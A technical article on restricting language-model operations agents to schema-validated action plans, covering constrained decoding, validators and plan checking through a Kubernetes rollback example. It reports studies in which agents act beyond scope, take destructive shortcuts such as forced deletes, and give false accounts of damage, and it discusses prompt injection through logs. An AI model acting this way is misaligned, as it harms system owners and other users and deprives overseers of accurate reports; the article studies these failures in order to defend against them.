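# Constraining language models to structured, validated action plans in automated operations

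## From free-form commands to action plans

Automated operations is the use of software to keep other systems running, such as online services, communication networks, factories and power plants. Some of this work involves reading data from a system to detect a fault and find its cause. The rest involves changing the system by restarting a program, moving traffic elsewhere or going back to an earlier release. Operators have scripted parts of this work for decades. Language models can also read the tickets, manuals and handover notes that hold much of the context, and use them to choose the next step.

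An *operations agent* is a language model connected to tools that diagnose, repair or reconfigure a running system. It reads the logs, measurements and alerts that the system reports about itself, which are called *telemetry*. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built a live test cluster with 90 staged failures and gave agents access to performance figures, logs, traces (records of one request's route through many services) and a command line. The agents ran about 19 to 28 read commands before first attempting a repair, and read-only cluster commands made up 60–72% of their tool calls.

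Most of the danger lies in the remaining commands, those that change the system. The *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, its name for this kind of work, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. The figure is Google's own and predates language-model agents, but it explains why operators guard the step from reading a system to changing it.

### One repair, written two ways

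Take an invented online shop. Its service "checkout" runs as 10 identical copies under Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that starts and replaces such copies across a cluster of machines. At 14:02 the shop's engineers put out release v42, and the share of failed requests rises from 0.4% to 9%. An agent reads the logs, notices the timing and concludes that checkout should return to v41. With a command line at its disposal, it can write:

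```
kubectl rollout undo deployment/checkout
```

This is a *free-form command*, meaning text that the model writes and that is run unchanged. Its syntax is correct, but its effect depends on what happened just before it ran. The Kubernetes reference page *kubectl rollout undo* gives the previous revision as the default target, and the option for choosing another takes a revision number, not a release name such as v41. If an engineer raised checkout's memory limit at 14:10, the previous revision is v42 with the old limit, and the command reinstalls the faulty release. If a colleague instead rolled back by hand at 14:11, the command also brings v42 back.

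A command line also allows far more than this repair needs. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 routine operations tasks and wrote 32 versions of each instruction, from fully explicit to vague. They gave these to five pairings of agent software and model, working in containers with confirmation prompts switched off. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it touched the wrong object or went beyond the necessary scope. These were 27.0–46.3% of all runs, since agents often stopped or asked a question. Vagueness about the target did the most harm. Among runs with an action, the fully correct share fell from 67.9% when the instruction identified one object to 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. For the same operations, agents were hardly more cautious on shared or production systems, where they acted in 64.0% of runs, than on contained ones, where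 they acted in 65.5%. Most of the instructions were vague by design and the models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) are not the strongest now available, so these rates don't predict how often agents would fail in a well-run operation. The more durable finding is that agents without a clear target often picked a plausible one and ran the command.

Observations from shared supercomputers support this. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), agents issued the forced-delete command `rm -f` 4.3 times as often as humans in aggregate. They also opened file permissions to every user and piped downloaded scripts straight into a shell. The count does not show how many deletions were mistakes. The paper describes such actions as convenient shortcuts rather than malice, but they can still harm other people using the machine.

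Outsiders can also exploit the agent's access through *prompt injection*, which means placing text in a model's input to make it follow their instructions. They can do this through logs and tickets, which contain text written by customers and strangers. If the agent has an unrestricted command line, a successful injection lets the attacker do anything the agent's account can do.

An *action plan* is a list of proposed actions in a fixed, machine-readable form, each with a type, a target and parameters. Here is the checkout repair as a plan in JSON, a common text format built from named fields:

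```json
{"actions": [{
  "type": "rollback_release",
  "target": "checkout",
  "parameters": {"from": "v42", "to": "v41"},
  "evidence": {"metric": "failed_requests_percent",
               "time": "14:07", "value": 9},
  "expected_effect": {"metric": "failed_requests_percent",
                      "below": 1, "within_minutes": 5},
  "way_back": {"type": "deploy_release", "release": "v42"}
}]}
```

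*Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier state after a change. Here the repair is itself a rollback to v41, so undoing it would mean returning to v42, which the shop would do only if v41 did worse. A *schema*, a machine-readable description of which fields and values a plan may contain, fixes the plan's layout. If the schema also fixes the list of action types, the shop has a *closed action vocabulary*, and the model can propose only actions of those types. The cited measurement satisfies an *evidence requirement*, a rule that an action must cite a measurement actually recorded in the system.

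A shell command may still run in the end, but ordinary software, written and tested in advance, generates it. That software can look up which revision number holds v41 and exit without making changes if v42 is no longer the running release.

Limiting agents to a fixed vocabulary of actions makes them less flexible. In the trials by Clark and colleagues, one agent made repairs mostly by editing configuration in place. Two others relied more on restarting services, and one of those also started temporary containers to test the network. A vocabulary of rollbacks and restarts would exclude some of this useful work. Adding an "edit configuration" action with a free-text parameter would allow the edits, but the vocabulary would no longer be closed in practice, because the parameter would accept any text.

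### Propose, validate, execute, observe

A structured plan is useful because other software can inspect it. The model proposes a plan, and a separate component, the *validator*, accepts or rejects it before execution. An executor, which holds credentials that the model lacks, carries out accepted plans, and monitoring software then observes the results.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, *Computer Science Review*, February 2027), a survey of agents for networks and IT systems, traces this path through an incident much like the one at checkout. A service becomes too slow after a routine deployment. The agent retrieves recent changes, runs a few queries to distinguish between the possible causes, and proposes a rollback or a traffic shift. The proposal then goes through policy checks and a trial on a small part of the system, with conditions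 that trigger a reversal. The survey treats permission to draft a change as separate from permission to apply it.

*From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design with the same division of labour for recovering from faults in industrial plants. The model uses a description of what the plant's equipment permits to propose an ordered set of commands and setpoint changes. Conventional software applies the rules, checks the constraints and runs the simulations.

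Observation should be a separate step because the agent's account of its work is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 incidents and exploits involving agents that handle files. In 68% of the reports with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. Such a collection over-represents failures, so the percentages describe only how agents behave after damage. Operators need a second source at that point, and an *effect check* provides one by comparing the effect the plan predicted with what telemetry shows after the action. For checkout, software reads the failure rate five minutes after the rollback and compares it with the predicted 1%. Confirmation from Kubernetes that it accepted the request is not enough, because the service may still be failing.

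### Six questions about one plan

Engineers and vendors call plans "valid" in several senses, and much confusion about safety comes from mixing up these senses. The checkout plan can fail in six ways.

| Question | How the checkout plan could fail | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it parse? | A closing bracket is missing | A parser |
| Does it fit the schema? | The type is "fix_service", which the vocabulary lacks | A schema check |
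| Do its targets exist? | The target is "check-out", or nobody ever built the release | A look-up in the live inventory |
| Is it permitted? | The agent's account may not change checkout, or a rule forbids releases during a sale | Access control and policy rules |
| Can it run in the present state? | Another rollout is under way, or the stored copy of v41 is gone | Queries of current state; a dry run |
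| Will it help? | The failures come from a bank's outage that also began at 14:02 | A simulation beforehand; an effect check afterwards |

Developers can settle the first two questions while the model is still writing. *Constrained decoding* blocks every token (the word fragment a model emits at each step) that would break a given grammar or schema. It has no access to the cluster, so it does not block a well-formed plan for a service that does not exist.

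Existing infrastructure already separates some of these questions. When Kubernetes receives a request to change something, it first checks who sent it and whether that account may make such a change. The request then goes through admission controllers, components that can reject it or fill in missing values. Next, Kubernetes validates the object against the rules for its type before storing it. An audit log records who did what. A disastrous request can still pass all of these checks. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) constructs an example in which a database agent, short of disk space, misreads a backup folder named "active" and deletes its contents. The command is correct, matches the approved patterns and falls within the agent's permissions, but it destroys the database's only restore points.

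Whether a plan can run depends on the state of the system at that moment. A *dry run* is a request that the real system processes and reports on without carrying out the change. If it succeeds at 14:10, the plan may still fail at 14:12 because a colleague has started another rollout. A *digital twin*, a simulation of a particular system started from its current state, can help predict whether the plan will help, to the extent that the simulation resembles the system.

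A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a successful repair. In tests by Clark and colleagues, repairs succeeded in 68–89% of the cases where the agent had found the right cause, and in 22–62% of those where it had not. Agents that had not found the cause sometimes succeeded by matching the symptom to a familiar remedy or by trying repairs until one worked.

An action can pass its effect check without fixing the fault. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment release that slowly fills its memory. Restarting a copy can lower response times for a while, but the fault remains. The restart would still pass a five-minute check. By the survey's standard, recovery is complete only when the service objective and the queues behind the service are back to an acceptable state, which takes longer to establish.

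### Older roots

These ideas predate language models. A runbook, or playbook, is a written procedure for a known kind of problem, and Google reports that recording best practice in playbooks made repairs roughly three times as fast as improvising. A closed action vocabulary resembles a runbook without the prose, since experts decide before an incident which steps will be available during it. Declarative configuration contributed the idea of describing a result instead of a procedure. For example, an operator declares that checkout should run 10 copies of v41, and Kubernetes controllers repeatedly compare the actual state with the declared one and correct any difference. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence dating to around 1970, described actions formally by listing the conditions that must hold before each action and the effects that follow from it. A planner could then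 search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to the goal. The expected effect in the checkout plan comes from that notation, but classical planners took the listed effects as true by definition, whereas a language model's prediction about checkout is a guess that telemetry may contradict.

### What the kinds of evidence can show

Claims about the safety of action plans rest on very different kinds of support. One kind is a formal proof, which shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Zhao and colleagues give the example of STRATUS, a repair agent. It is guaranteed not to make matters worse if nobody else changes the system at the same time, undoing a step restores the earlier state, and the risk taken stays within a bound. The engineer who edits checkout's memory limit at 14:10 breaks the first assumption, so the proof no longer applies.

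Controlled experiments isolate causes. Ji and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied only the instruction, so they can attribute the errors to vagueness, but they worked with simplified copies of real systems. Adversarial tests show which attacks get through a particular defence. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* tested planted instructions against a simulated agent. The attacks succeeded 64.0% of the time with no guard, 4.0% with schema and policy checks alone, and never with the full set of gates. Because a script stood in for the language model, these results measure the gates but do not show what a real model, or an attacker who adapts, would do. Trials in test systems and simulators add interacting components and visible consequences, but the experimenters choose the faults.

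Evidence from deployed systems reflects real conditions but often lacks a comparison. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence on a scale that runs from untested concepts through benchmarks, replayed incidents, and reported use to controlled comparisons of outcomes in production. They argue that only a controlled comparison in production establishes that a system improves recovery. The only example they found was of Narya, an older system without a language model that chose among a narrow set of preventive actions for virtual machines over fifteen months. Accident reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the runs without accidents.

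The systems with the most authority to act have the least evidence supporting them. Of the 22 language-model systems in that audit, 14 only advise, six investigate without changing anything, and two make changes on their own. Neither of those two is supported by a controlled comparison in production. Bilal and colleagues, who searched the literature up to late August 2026, examined 13 operational systems and found none whose evaluation covered the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback.

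## What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding rules out two of the six ways the checkout plan can fail, invalid syntax and schema violations. The guarantee is formal and depends on conditions that matter in operations. Constrained decoding also changes which valid plan the model is likely to produce.

### From schema to mask

At each step, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The vocabulary usually holds tens of thousands of tokens. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the draw. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, set out a version of the procedure that runs as follows:

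1. Software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules describing every text that the schema permits.
2. It turns the grammar into an automaton. This is a simple machine with a list of states and a rule giving the next state for each character it reads. Some states are accepting, which means that the text may end there.
3. As the model writes, the automaton tracks the text so far. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. A token is valid only if reading it leads to a live state.
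4. The software gives every other token a probability of zero. In practice, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it sets their scores to minus infinity before the scores become probabilities.
5. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model draws a token, the automaton moves to its new state, and the cycle repeats.

Let *p(t | x)* be the model's probability for token *t* after the text *x*, and let *A(x)* be the set of valid tokens at that point. The masked probability *q* is then:

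```
q(t | x) = p(t | x) / Z(x)    if t is in A(x)
q(t | x) = 0                  otherwise

Z(x) = the sum of p(u | x) over every token u in A(x)
```

Suppose the agent has reached the action type in its plan, and the schema permits restarts, rollbacks and scaling but no deletions. For simplicity, treat each word as one token:

| Next word | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.50 | 0 |
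| restart | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| rollback | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| scale | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The three permitted words had a combined probability of 0.50, so the software divides each word's probability by 0.50. Their proportions stay the same, and a restart remains twice as likely as a rollback. But the resulting plan doesn't show that the model gave "delete" a probability of 0.50. If that probability had been 0.999, the software would have scaled the remaining 0.001 up to 1, and the plan would look the same. Operators who run their own model can log *Z(x)*, the combined probability of the permitted words, because a very small value shows that the model strongly favored something the schema excludes.

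A vocabulary should include a way to decline, such as an action type "escalate_to_human", because the mask otherwise forces the model to choose a repair even when none fits. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, similarly warns that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it always tries to follow the schema. The guide suggests instructing the model to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence in such cases.

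Willard and Louf's own contribution was mainly speed. A simple implementation tests every token in the vocabulary at every step, which means 50,257 tokens for the GPT-2 vocabulary in their comparison. They instead go through the vocabulary once in advance and record which tokens are valid in each state, so finding them during generation takes one look-up. They illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask blocks only "A". Once the model has written ".2", only "42" and "1" remain valid, since a number can't have a second decimal point.

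### Nested brackets and split words

An automaton of this kind stores only its current state. With a fixed number of states, it cannot track brackets nested to arbitrary depth, and JSON requires every closing bracket to match the most recent one still open. In the checkout plan, the release names are nested four levels deep, inside the parameters, the action, the list of actions and the outer object. When the parameters end, the engine (the software that computes the mask) needs a record that the surrounding action is still open.

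A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack, a list of symbols from which the machine can read only the most recent one. It adds a symbol for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. Willard and Louf extend their method to pushdown automata, which makes the index more complicated because the valid tokens depend on the contents of the stack as well as on the state.

If a schema has a fixed maximum depth, software can write out every level and do without the stack. A recursive schema, which refers to itself, has no such maximum. An operator might want one for plans in which any step can contain a complete fallback plan. OpenAI's guide includes a recursive example but limits schemas to 10 levels of nesting. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the corresponding guide for the Claude models, lists recursive schemas as unsupported. A flat list of numbered steps, in which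 each step includes the number of its fallback, works with both. The validator must then check that each fallback step exists, because the grammar no longer ensures it.

Token boundaries cause a different difficulty. A model's vocabulary is built from text statistics, so its tokens need not match a grammar's symbols. Willard and Louf give the example of a Python function called foo, where the single token "oo(" might complete the function's name and open the bracket after it. In an action plan, one token may close a string, close an object and add the comma before the next field. The engine has to process each of these symbols in turn, updating the stack, before it can determine whether the token is valid.

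A token can also end partway through a symbol. If the model writes "r" for an action type, both "restart" and "rollback" remain possible. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three operators, bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the letters "bv", the parser has not advanced, because it needs a complete symbol, but the lexer, which groups characters into symbols, has already narrowed the choice to three. An engine therefore needs both the lexer and the parser. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) analyses the vocabulary and the grammar's basic symbols together in advance, so the decoder skips combinations of symbols that no token can produce.

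### Masking and the choice between valid plans

Masking gives a different result from asking the model for many plans and keeping only the valid ones. The mask depends only on whether a valid continuation exists after each token, regardless of how likely the model is to write one.

Suppose a plan can open with action A or action B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of its continuations from A fit the schema. B has a probability of 0.1, and all its continuations fit. Both openings are valid so far, so the mask leaves them alone, and the model picks A 90% of the time. Among complete valid plans, however, the share of A is:

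```
0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8%
```

In operations, A might be "scale_service", whose schema requires a whole number of copies, although the model nearly always continues with the word "auto". B might be the rollback. Under masking, the model usually starts the scaling action, the engine blocks "auto", and the model writes the most probable number that is still allowed. The plan sets the cluster to run a number of copies to which the model gave almost no probability, but it passes the schema check, so nobody gets the alert that a rejected plan would have triggered.

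Özgü and colleagues use a simpler example, adapted from earlier work. A grammar permits 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. A model that chooses every digit at random gives each string the same probability, so each permitted string should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time and the other four must then also be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

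Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, does not remove the effect. A faster model drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them together. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the usual combination of masking and speculative decoding still samples from the product of the rescaled step-by-step probabilities rather than from the model's distribution over complete valid outputs.

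In principle, the correction is to multiply each valid token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would finish with a valid output, and then rescale. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance the expected future grammaticality, a term Park and colleagues introduced in their 2024 work on grammar-aligned decoding. In the example above, this chance is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Computing it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is infeasible for a real model.

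Researchers have therefore proposed approximations. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, generates outputs repeatedly and removes the probability of openings that earlier attempts showed cannot lead to a valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* reports that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and proposes Markov chain Monte Carlo instead. These methods move from one candidate output to another, accepting or rejecting each move so that, in the long run, each output appears as often as it should. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes another approach, sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial outputs in parallel and adjusts their weights.

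All of these methods need extra computation for every request. Özgü and colleagues designed SHIM to do most of that computation once per grammar. SHIM collects 1,000 outputs that the model wrote without constraints and records which of them parsed. A small statistical model then learns to predict whether an output will end up valid from the parser's state, the lexer's state and the next token. During generation, SHIM uses that prediction to adjust the masked probabilities. The average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, was four to five times lower with the full version of SHIM than with plain masking, and about ten times lower than with ASAp. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

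These tests used grammars for bit-vector formulas and database queries, so the size of the gain for action plans is unknown. It should depend on how well the model knows the schema. If every valid token has the same chance of leading to a valid finish, the correction factors cancel and plain masking is exact. Providers try to bring models closer to this condition. Anthropic's service automatically adds an instruction explaining the expected format, and OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, its 2024 launch announcement, reports training models to understand complex schemas as well as constraining them. Distortion should be worst when a schema contains an unusual restriction that the model would normally ignore, as with "auto" above. Stating the permitted values in the prompt is an easy precaution against this.

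Even a perfect correction only reproduces the model's own probabilities over valid plans. If the model has misdiagnosed the fault, the corrected probabilities match its mistaken ones more closely and still favour the wrong repair. For this reason, *GrammarRL* instead uses reinforcement learning to improve the meaning of what a model writes under a grammar.

### Three conditions on the guarantee

The output fits the schema if generation runs to its end, the grammar expresses everything in the schema, and the engine has no errors. Every permitted token leaves the automaton in a live state, and the engine permits the end-of-text marker only in an accepting state, so the grammar allows any finished text.

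According to both providers' guides, a response can hit its token limit and stop partway through. A higher limit helps when a plan is long, but not when the decoder keeps opening new brackets. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised the limit in its JSON tests from 512 tokens to 4,096, but the share of outputs that fitted the schema hardly changed and stayed well below 100% for every existing method. Opening another nested object is valid at each step, and a plain mask does not steer the model towards closing the objects it has opened. The paper's method measures how far the text is from a permissible ending and guides the decoder towards one. White space can cause the same problem, since JSON allows any amount of it between fields. OpenAI's guide describes an unending stream of white space as a known risk in JSON mode, an older feature that enforces JSON syntax without a schema.

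Executing an unfinished plan is dangerous. Both companies can stream a response, sending each part as the model writes it. An executor that acted on the stream might take traffic away from one service before the model had written the step that sends it elsewhere. The executor should wait for the complete plan and check why generation stopped.

The guarantee also doesn't cover refusals. When Claude declines a request on safety grounds, Anthropic's API still returns HTTP status 200 (success), but the text may not match the schema. The field that gives the reason Claude stopped identifies the response as a refusal. OpenAI's API also reports refusals in a separate field. Incident reports full of attack logs could plausibly trigger refusals, so operations software needs to handle them.

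The supported parts of the schema language differ between providers and change over time. Anthropic's guide in October 2026 and OpenAI's in August 2026 compare as follows:

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Not supported | Supported, except in fine-tuned models |
| Recursive schemas | Not supported | Supported |
| Optional fields | At most 24 per request | None; a field may hold "null" instead |
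| Lists of permitted values | Supported, but capital letters may differ | Supported, up to 1,000 values per schema |
| Fields absent from the schema | Always excluded | Always excluded |

The first row matters for an action that scales a service. OpenAI can include a limit of 20 copies in the grammar. Anthropic requires the schema to list the numbers from 1 to 20, and its guide *Strict tool use* uses such a list for the number of airline passengers. Without the list, a later check must enforce the limit. A request containing an unsupported feature produces an error, which is safer than silently ignoring the rule. However, Anthropic's programming libraries can change such a schema before sending it, so the developer has to know which limits will still constrain the model's output.

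Google's *Structured outputs* describes a similar feature for the Gemini models, including for tool inputs, and *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced its extension to all actively supported Gemini models. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that commercial services such as OpenAI's did not reveal token probabilities, so outsiders could not apply a mask. Providers now apply the mask themselves. Operators who run their own models can use open tools such as Outlines and XGrammar, which Özgü and colleagues report are built into widely used serving software.

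A correct engine is the hardest condition to verify from outside. Anthropic documents that a value may come back capitalized differently from the schema, with no error. This mostly affects words after a space, so a service called "checkout" is at little risk, but names that differ only in capitalization are unsafe. Users of OpenAI's community forum reported in October 2026 that strict schemas had no effect when requests ran in background mode, and that the service had begun to reject schemas it used to accept. Nobody has independently confirmed these reports. The translation from schema to grammar can also fail. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), the conversion script failed to produce a valid grammar for some schemas in a standard test set.

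Anthropic's grammar for a JSON response constrains Claude's direct answer but not its tool calls. If the agent also has a command-line tool, a strict format for the final plan doesn't restrict the commands it runs before writing that plan. Tools have their own strict setting, available for up to 20 tools per request. Anthropic advises developers who reach the limits to reserve this setting for tools where a violation would cause real problems. For an operations agent, those are the tools that make changes.

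Re-checking the finished plan with an ordinary parser and schema validator takes little time and covers all three conditions. It does not catch errors of meaning. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a response can conform to its schema and still be factually false.

### Validate and retry

The older alternative is to let the model write freely, check the result and ask again if it fails. It works with any model, and the check can be any program, including one that compares two fields or looks up a service in the cluster. OpenAI's guide recommends it where schema enforcement is unavailable. If each attempt is valid with probability *v*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid plan in *k* attempts is:

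```
1 − (1 − v)^k
```

If *v*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.9, at least one of three attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time. If *v* is 0.4, that falls to 78%, and it takes ten attempts to pass 99%. A *v* of 0.4 is plausible for older models. In OpenAI's launch announcement, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored less than 40% on the company's own test of complex schemas, while a newer model with constrained output scored 100%. Because both the model and the method changed, the comparison can't show how much the constraint contributed.

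The one theoretical advantage of retrying is that it can avoid the distortion that masking causes. If every attempt starts from the same prompt and the loop keeps the first valid plan, the procedure is rejection sampling, and the result follows the model's own distribution over valid plans. In the example with openings A and B, retrying would choose A about 8% of the time, as it should, and would need about nine attempts on average.

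Attempts at the same incident are not independent in the sense the formula requires, because they share a model, a prompt and a set of logs. Whatever caused the first failure is still there on the second attempt. With sampling randomness set to zero, a retry may repeat the same text. Suppose that nine incidents in ten are easy, with a 99% chance of a valid plan per attempt, and the tenth is hard, with a 9% chance. The average is 90%, for which the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success within three attempts. The real figure is 92.5%, and even ten attempts reach only 96.1%. Variation between incidents always makes the success rate after retries lower than the formula gives for the average, and the failures are concentrated in the unusual incidents, where help is most needed.

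Returning the validator's error message to the model also makes the attempts dependent on each other, which is often useful. For example, the next attempt is more likely to succeed if the model is told that "check-out" does not exist and "checkout" does. But the loop then no longer samples from the original distribution, and it creates a different problem by searching for whatever the validator accepts.

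Retrying rejected plans, even without feedback, increases the risk of running a harmful plan that the validator wrongly accepts. Suppose 60% of attempts produce sound plans, 2% produce harmful plans that the validator accepts, and the validator rejects the other 38%. With a single attempt, the system runs a harmful plan 2% of the time. If it retries until a plan passes, it does so about 3.2% of the time, because each retry can produce another harmful plan that the validator accepts. Operators should limit the number of attempts and pass the incident to a person when the system reaches that limit.

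Anthropic presents strict tool use as removing the need to validate and retry tool calls. That is fair for type errors and missing fields, under the conditions above. Mistakes that a grammar cannot rule out still need a validator, and some will need a second attempt, so constrained decoding works well alongside a retry loop.

### A schema filled from the live system

A schema can also help with the third of the six questions, whether the targets exist. Just before asking for a plan, software can query the inventory and write the current names into the list of permitted values. The model then cannot name a service called "check-out" if none exists. Releases require more care, because v41 may exist for checkout and not for the shopping cart. The software can write a separate block for each service:

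```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "type":   {"const": "rollback_release"},
   "target": {"const": "checkout"},
   "from":   {"const": "v42"},
   "to":     {"enum": ["v39", "v40", "v41"]}},
 "required": ["type", "target", "from", "to"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The full schema lets the model choose among these blocks. It can also leave out services that the agent's account may not change, so that the model never proposes a forbidden target. The access controls must still stay in place, because any error in the list of allowed services carries over to the mask.

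Such schemas grow quickly. Forty services with 25 stored releases each reach OpenAI's limit of 1,000 values. Anthropic stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds, and may reject one as too complex before that. Google Cloud's *Structured output* notes that the schema counts towards the model's input limit. One workaround is to have the model first pick a service from a plain list of names, and then have the software build a small schema with only that service's releases.

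Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but any change to the schema's structure requires recompiling, which delays the first request. Changing the output format also discards the stored copy of the conversation that would make later requests cheaper. The software can reduce the delay, which is a particular problem during an outage, by rebuilding the schema only when the inventory has changed. Anthropic also stores compiled schemas separately from messages, with weaker protection for health data, and forbids patient information in them. A hospital that names its servers after patients or wards should check what its inventory contains before copying it into a schema.

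The order of fields can matter because a model writes from left to right. In the checkout plan, the action type comes first and the measurement that justifies it comes fourth, so the model chooses the repair before it cites any evidence. Putting the evidence first would at least let the model base its choice of action on text that includes the measurement. OpenAI's service keeps the schema's order. Anthropic's moves optional fields behind required ones, so an optional evidence field would still come after the action. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

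A list taken from a live system can become outdated as soon as the software has read it. If the software reads the inventory at 14:07 and the executor runs the plan at 14:12, a fresh look-up at 14:12 will show whether someone has deleted v41 or already rolled back checkout in between.

A service that appeared after 14:07 is harder to deal with. If an engineer launched "checkout-eu" at 14:08 and the failures come from it, the correct target is missing from the list, so the mask blocks it. The model may then write "checkout", a real service that the agent is allowed to change, and every later look-up will confirm that it exists. Without the mask, the model would have named the right service, and the validator could have found it in the current inventory. A permitted value such as "none_of_these" gives the model an alternative, but the model may not use it.

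Operators who run their own model can shorten the delay by checking the inventory during generation. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* describes Synchromesh, which applies rules about types and the scope of names, as well as syntax, while the model writes. A similar component could fetch the list of services when the model reaches the target field. The live system can still change before the plan runs, so the executor has to look up the target again immediately before it acts.

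## Checking a whole plan against rules

A plan can use only real services and permitted actions and still fail because its steps are in the wrong order. A validator can find such errors without running the plan if it has a description of what each action requires and changes.

### Preconditions, effects and valid plans

Classical planning supplies the notation. It treats the state of a system as a set of facts, such as "checkout runs v42". An action's *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it runs, and its *effects* are the facts it adds to the state or deletes from it. If *pre(a)*, *add(a)* and *del(a)* are these sets for an action *a*, and ⊆ means "is contained in", then:

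```
Action a can run in state s if     pre(a) ⊆ s
The state afterwards is            (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan a1, ..., an is valid from state s0 for the goal G if
   pre(ai) ⊆ s(i−1)    for every step i, and
   G ⊆ sn
```

In words, each step's preconditions hold in the state left by the steps before it, and the goal holds at the end.

Suppose the shop wants no customers on checkout while its copies restart. It keeps a second installation, the standby, which is set up with v41 but has no copies running. The repair now takes three actions:

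| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| start_standby | The standby has no copies | The standby has 10 copies |
| shift_traffic | The standby has 10 copies | Traffic goes to the standby instead of checkout |
| rollback_release | Checkout runs v42; v41 is stored; traffic goes to the standby | Checkout runs v41 instead of v42 |

In this order the plan is valid for the goal "checkout runs v41". If the model puts shift_traffic first, a schema that checks each action separately still accepts the plan, because every type, target and parameter is correct. The validator rejects it at the first step, because shift_traffic requires 10 standby copies and the state has none. If the plan had run, every customer would have been sent to a service with no running copies until the standby started.

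The goal test catches a different mistake. If the shop also wants traffic back on checkout, the correctly ordered plan can run from start to finish but is still invalid, because it lacks a fourth step to move customers back from the standby.

Planning researchers usually write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file lists the types of object and the available actions, and another gives the starting state and the goal. The standard validator is VAL, which *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) credits to Howey, Long and Fox (2004). *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) explains that VAL checks each action's preconditions in order and then compares the final state with the goal. This usually takes much less computation than finding a plan, because the validator follows only one of the many sequences a planner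 has to search. According to *PDDL2.1* (2011), which extends the language to time and quantities, a validator has to accept numeric conditions within a tolerance because computers have limited precision.

A validator is easier to trust than a planner mainly because it is a simpler program and easier to inspect. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) goes further, using a proof assistant to prove that a validator implements a formal definition of a correct plan. It also reports that parts of PDDL are ambiguous, so two people can disagree about whether a plan is valid even if they agree about how the real system behaves.

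### What a plan language can catch

A restricted plan language lets software find some errors without a description of preconditions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) describes an agent that writes one complete JSON plan for each user request. The plan can contain six kinds of step: fetching a stored result, calling a tool, passing text to a second language model that has no tools, showing something to the user, branching on a condition, and looping over a collection. Steps pass data through named variables. The language has no arithmetic or functions, so software can tell from the plan's text alone which steps depend on which.

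Before anything runs, SPA's validator confirms that every required field is present. A plan can't define a variable twice along the same path, use it before defining it, or use it outside the branch or loop that created it. Only the steps that fetch stored results may contain references to them.

None of this would catch the misordered checkout plan, because nothing in the text connects shift_traffic to start_standby. An engineer can connect them by making start_standby return an identifier for the new copies and shift_traffic require it. A plan in the wrong order then uses a variable before defining it, and the validator rejects it. This is an easy way to encode a precondition when one action produces something the next one needs.

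SPA checks a tool's arguments against the tool's schema only when it calls the tool. Some arguments come from earlier steps, so they can't be checked until those steps have run. But constants written into the plan could be checked before it starts. Because SPA doesn't do this, it would find a wrongly formatted release name in the third step only after the first two steps had changed the system.

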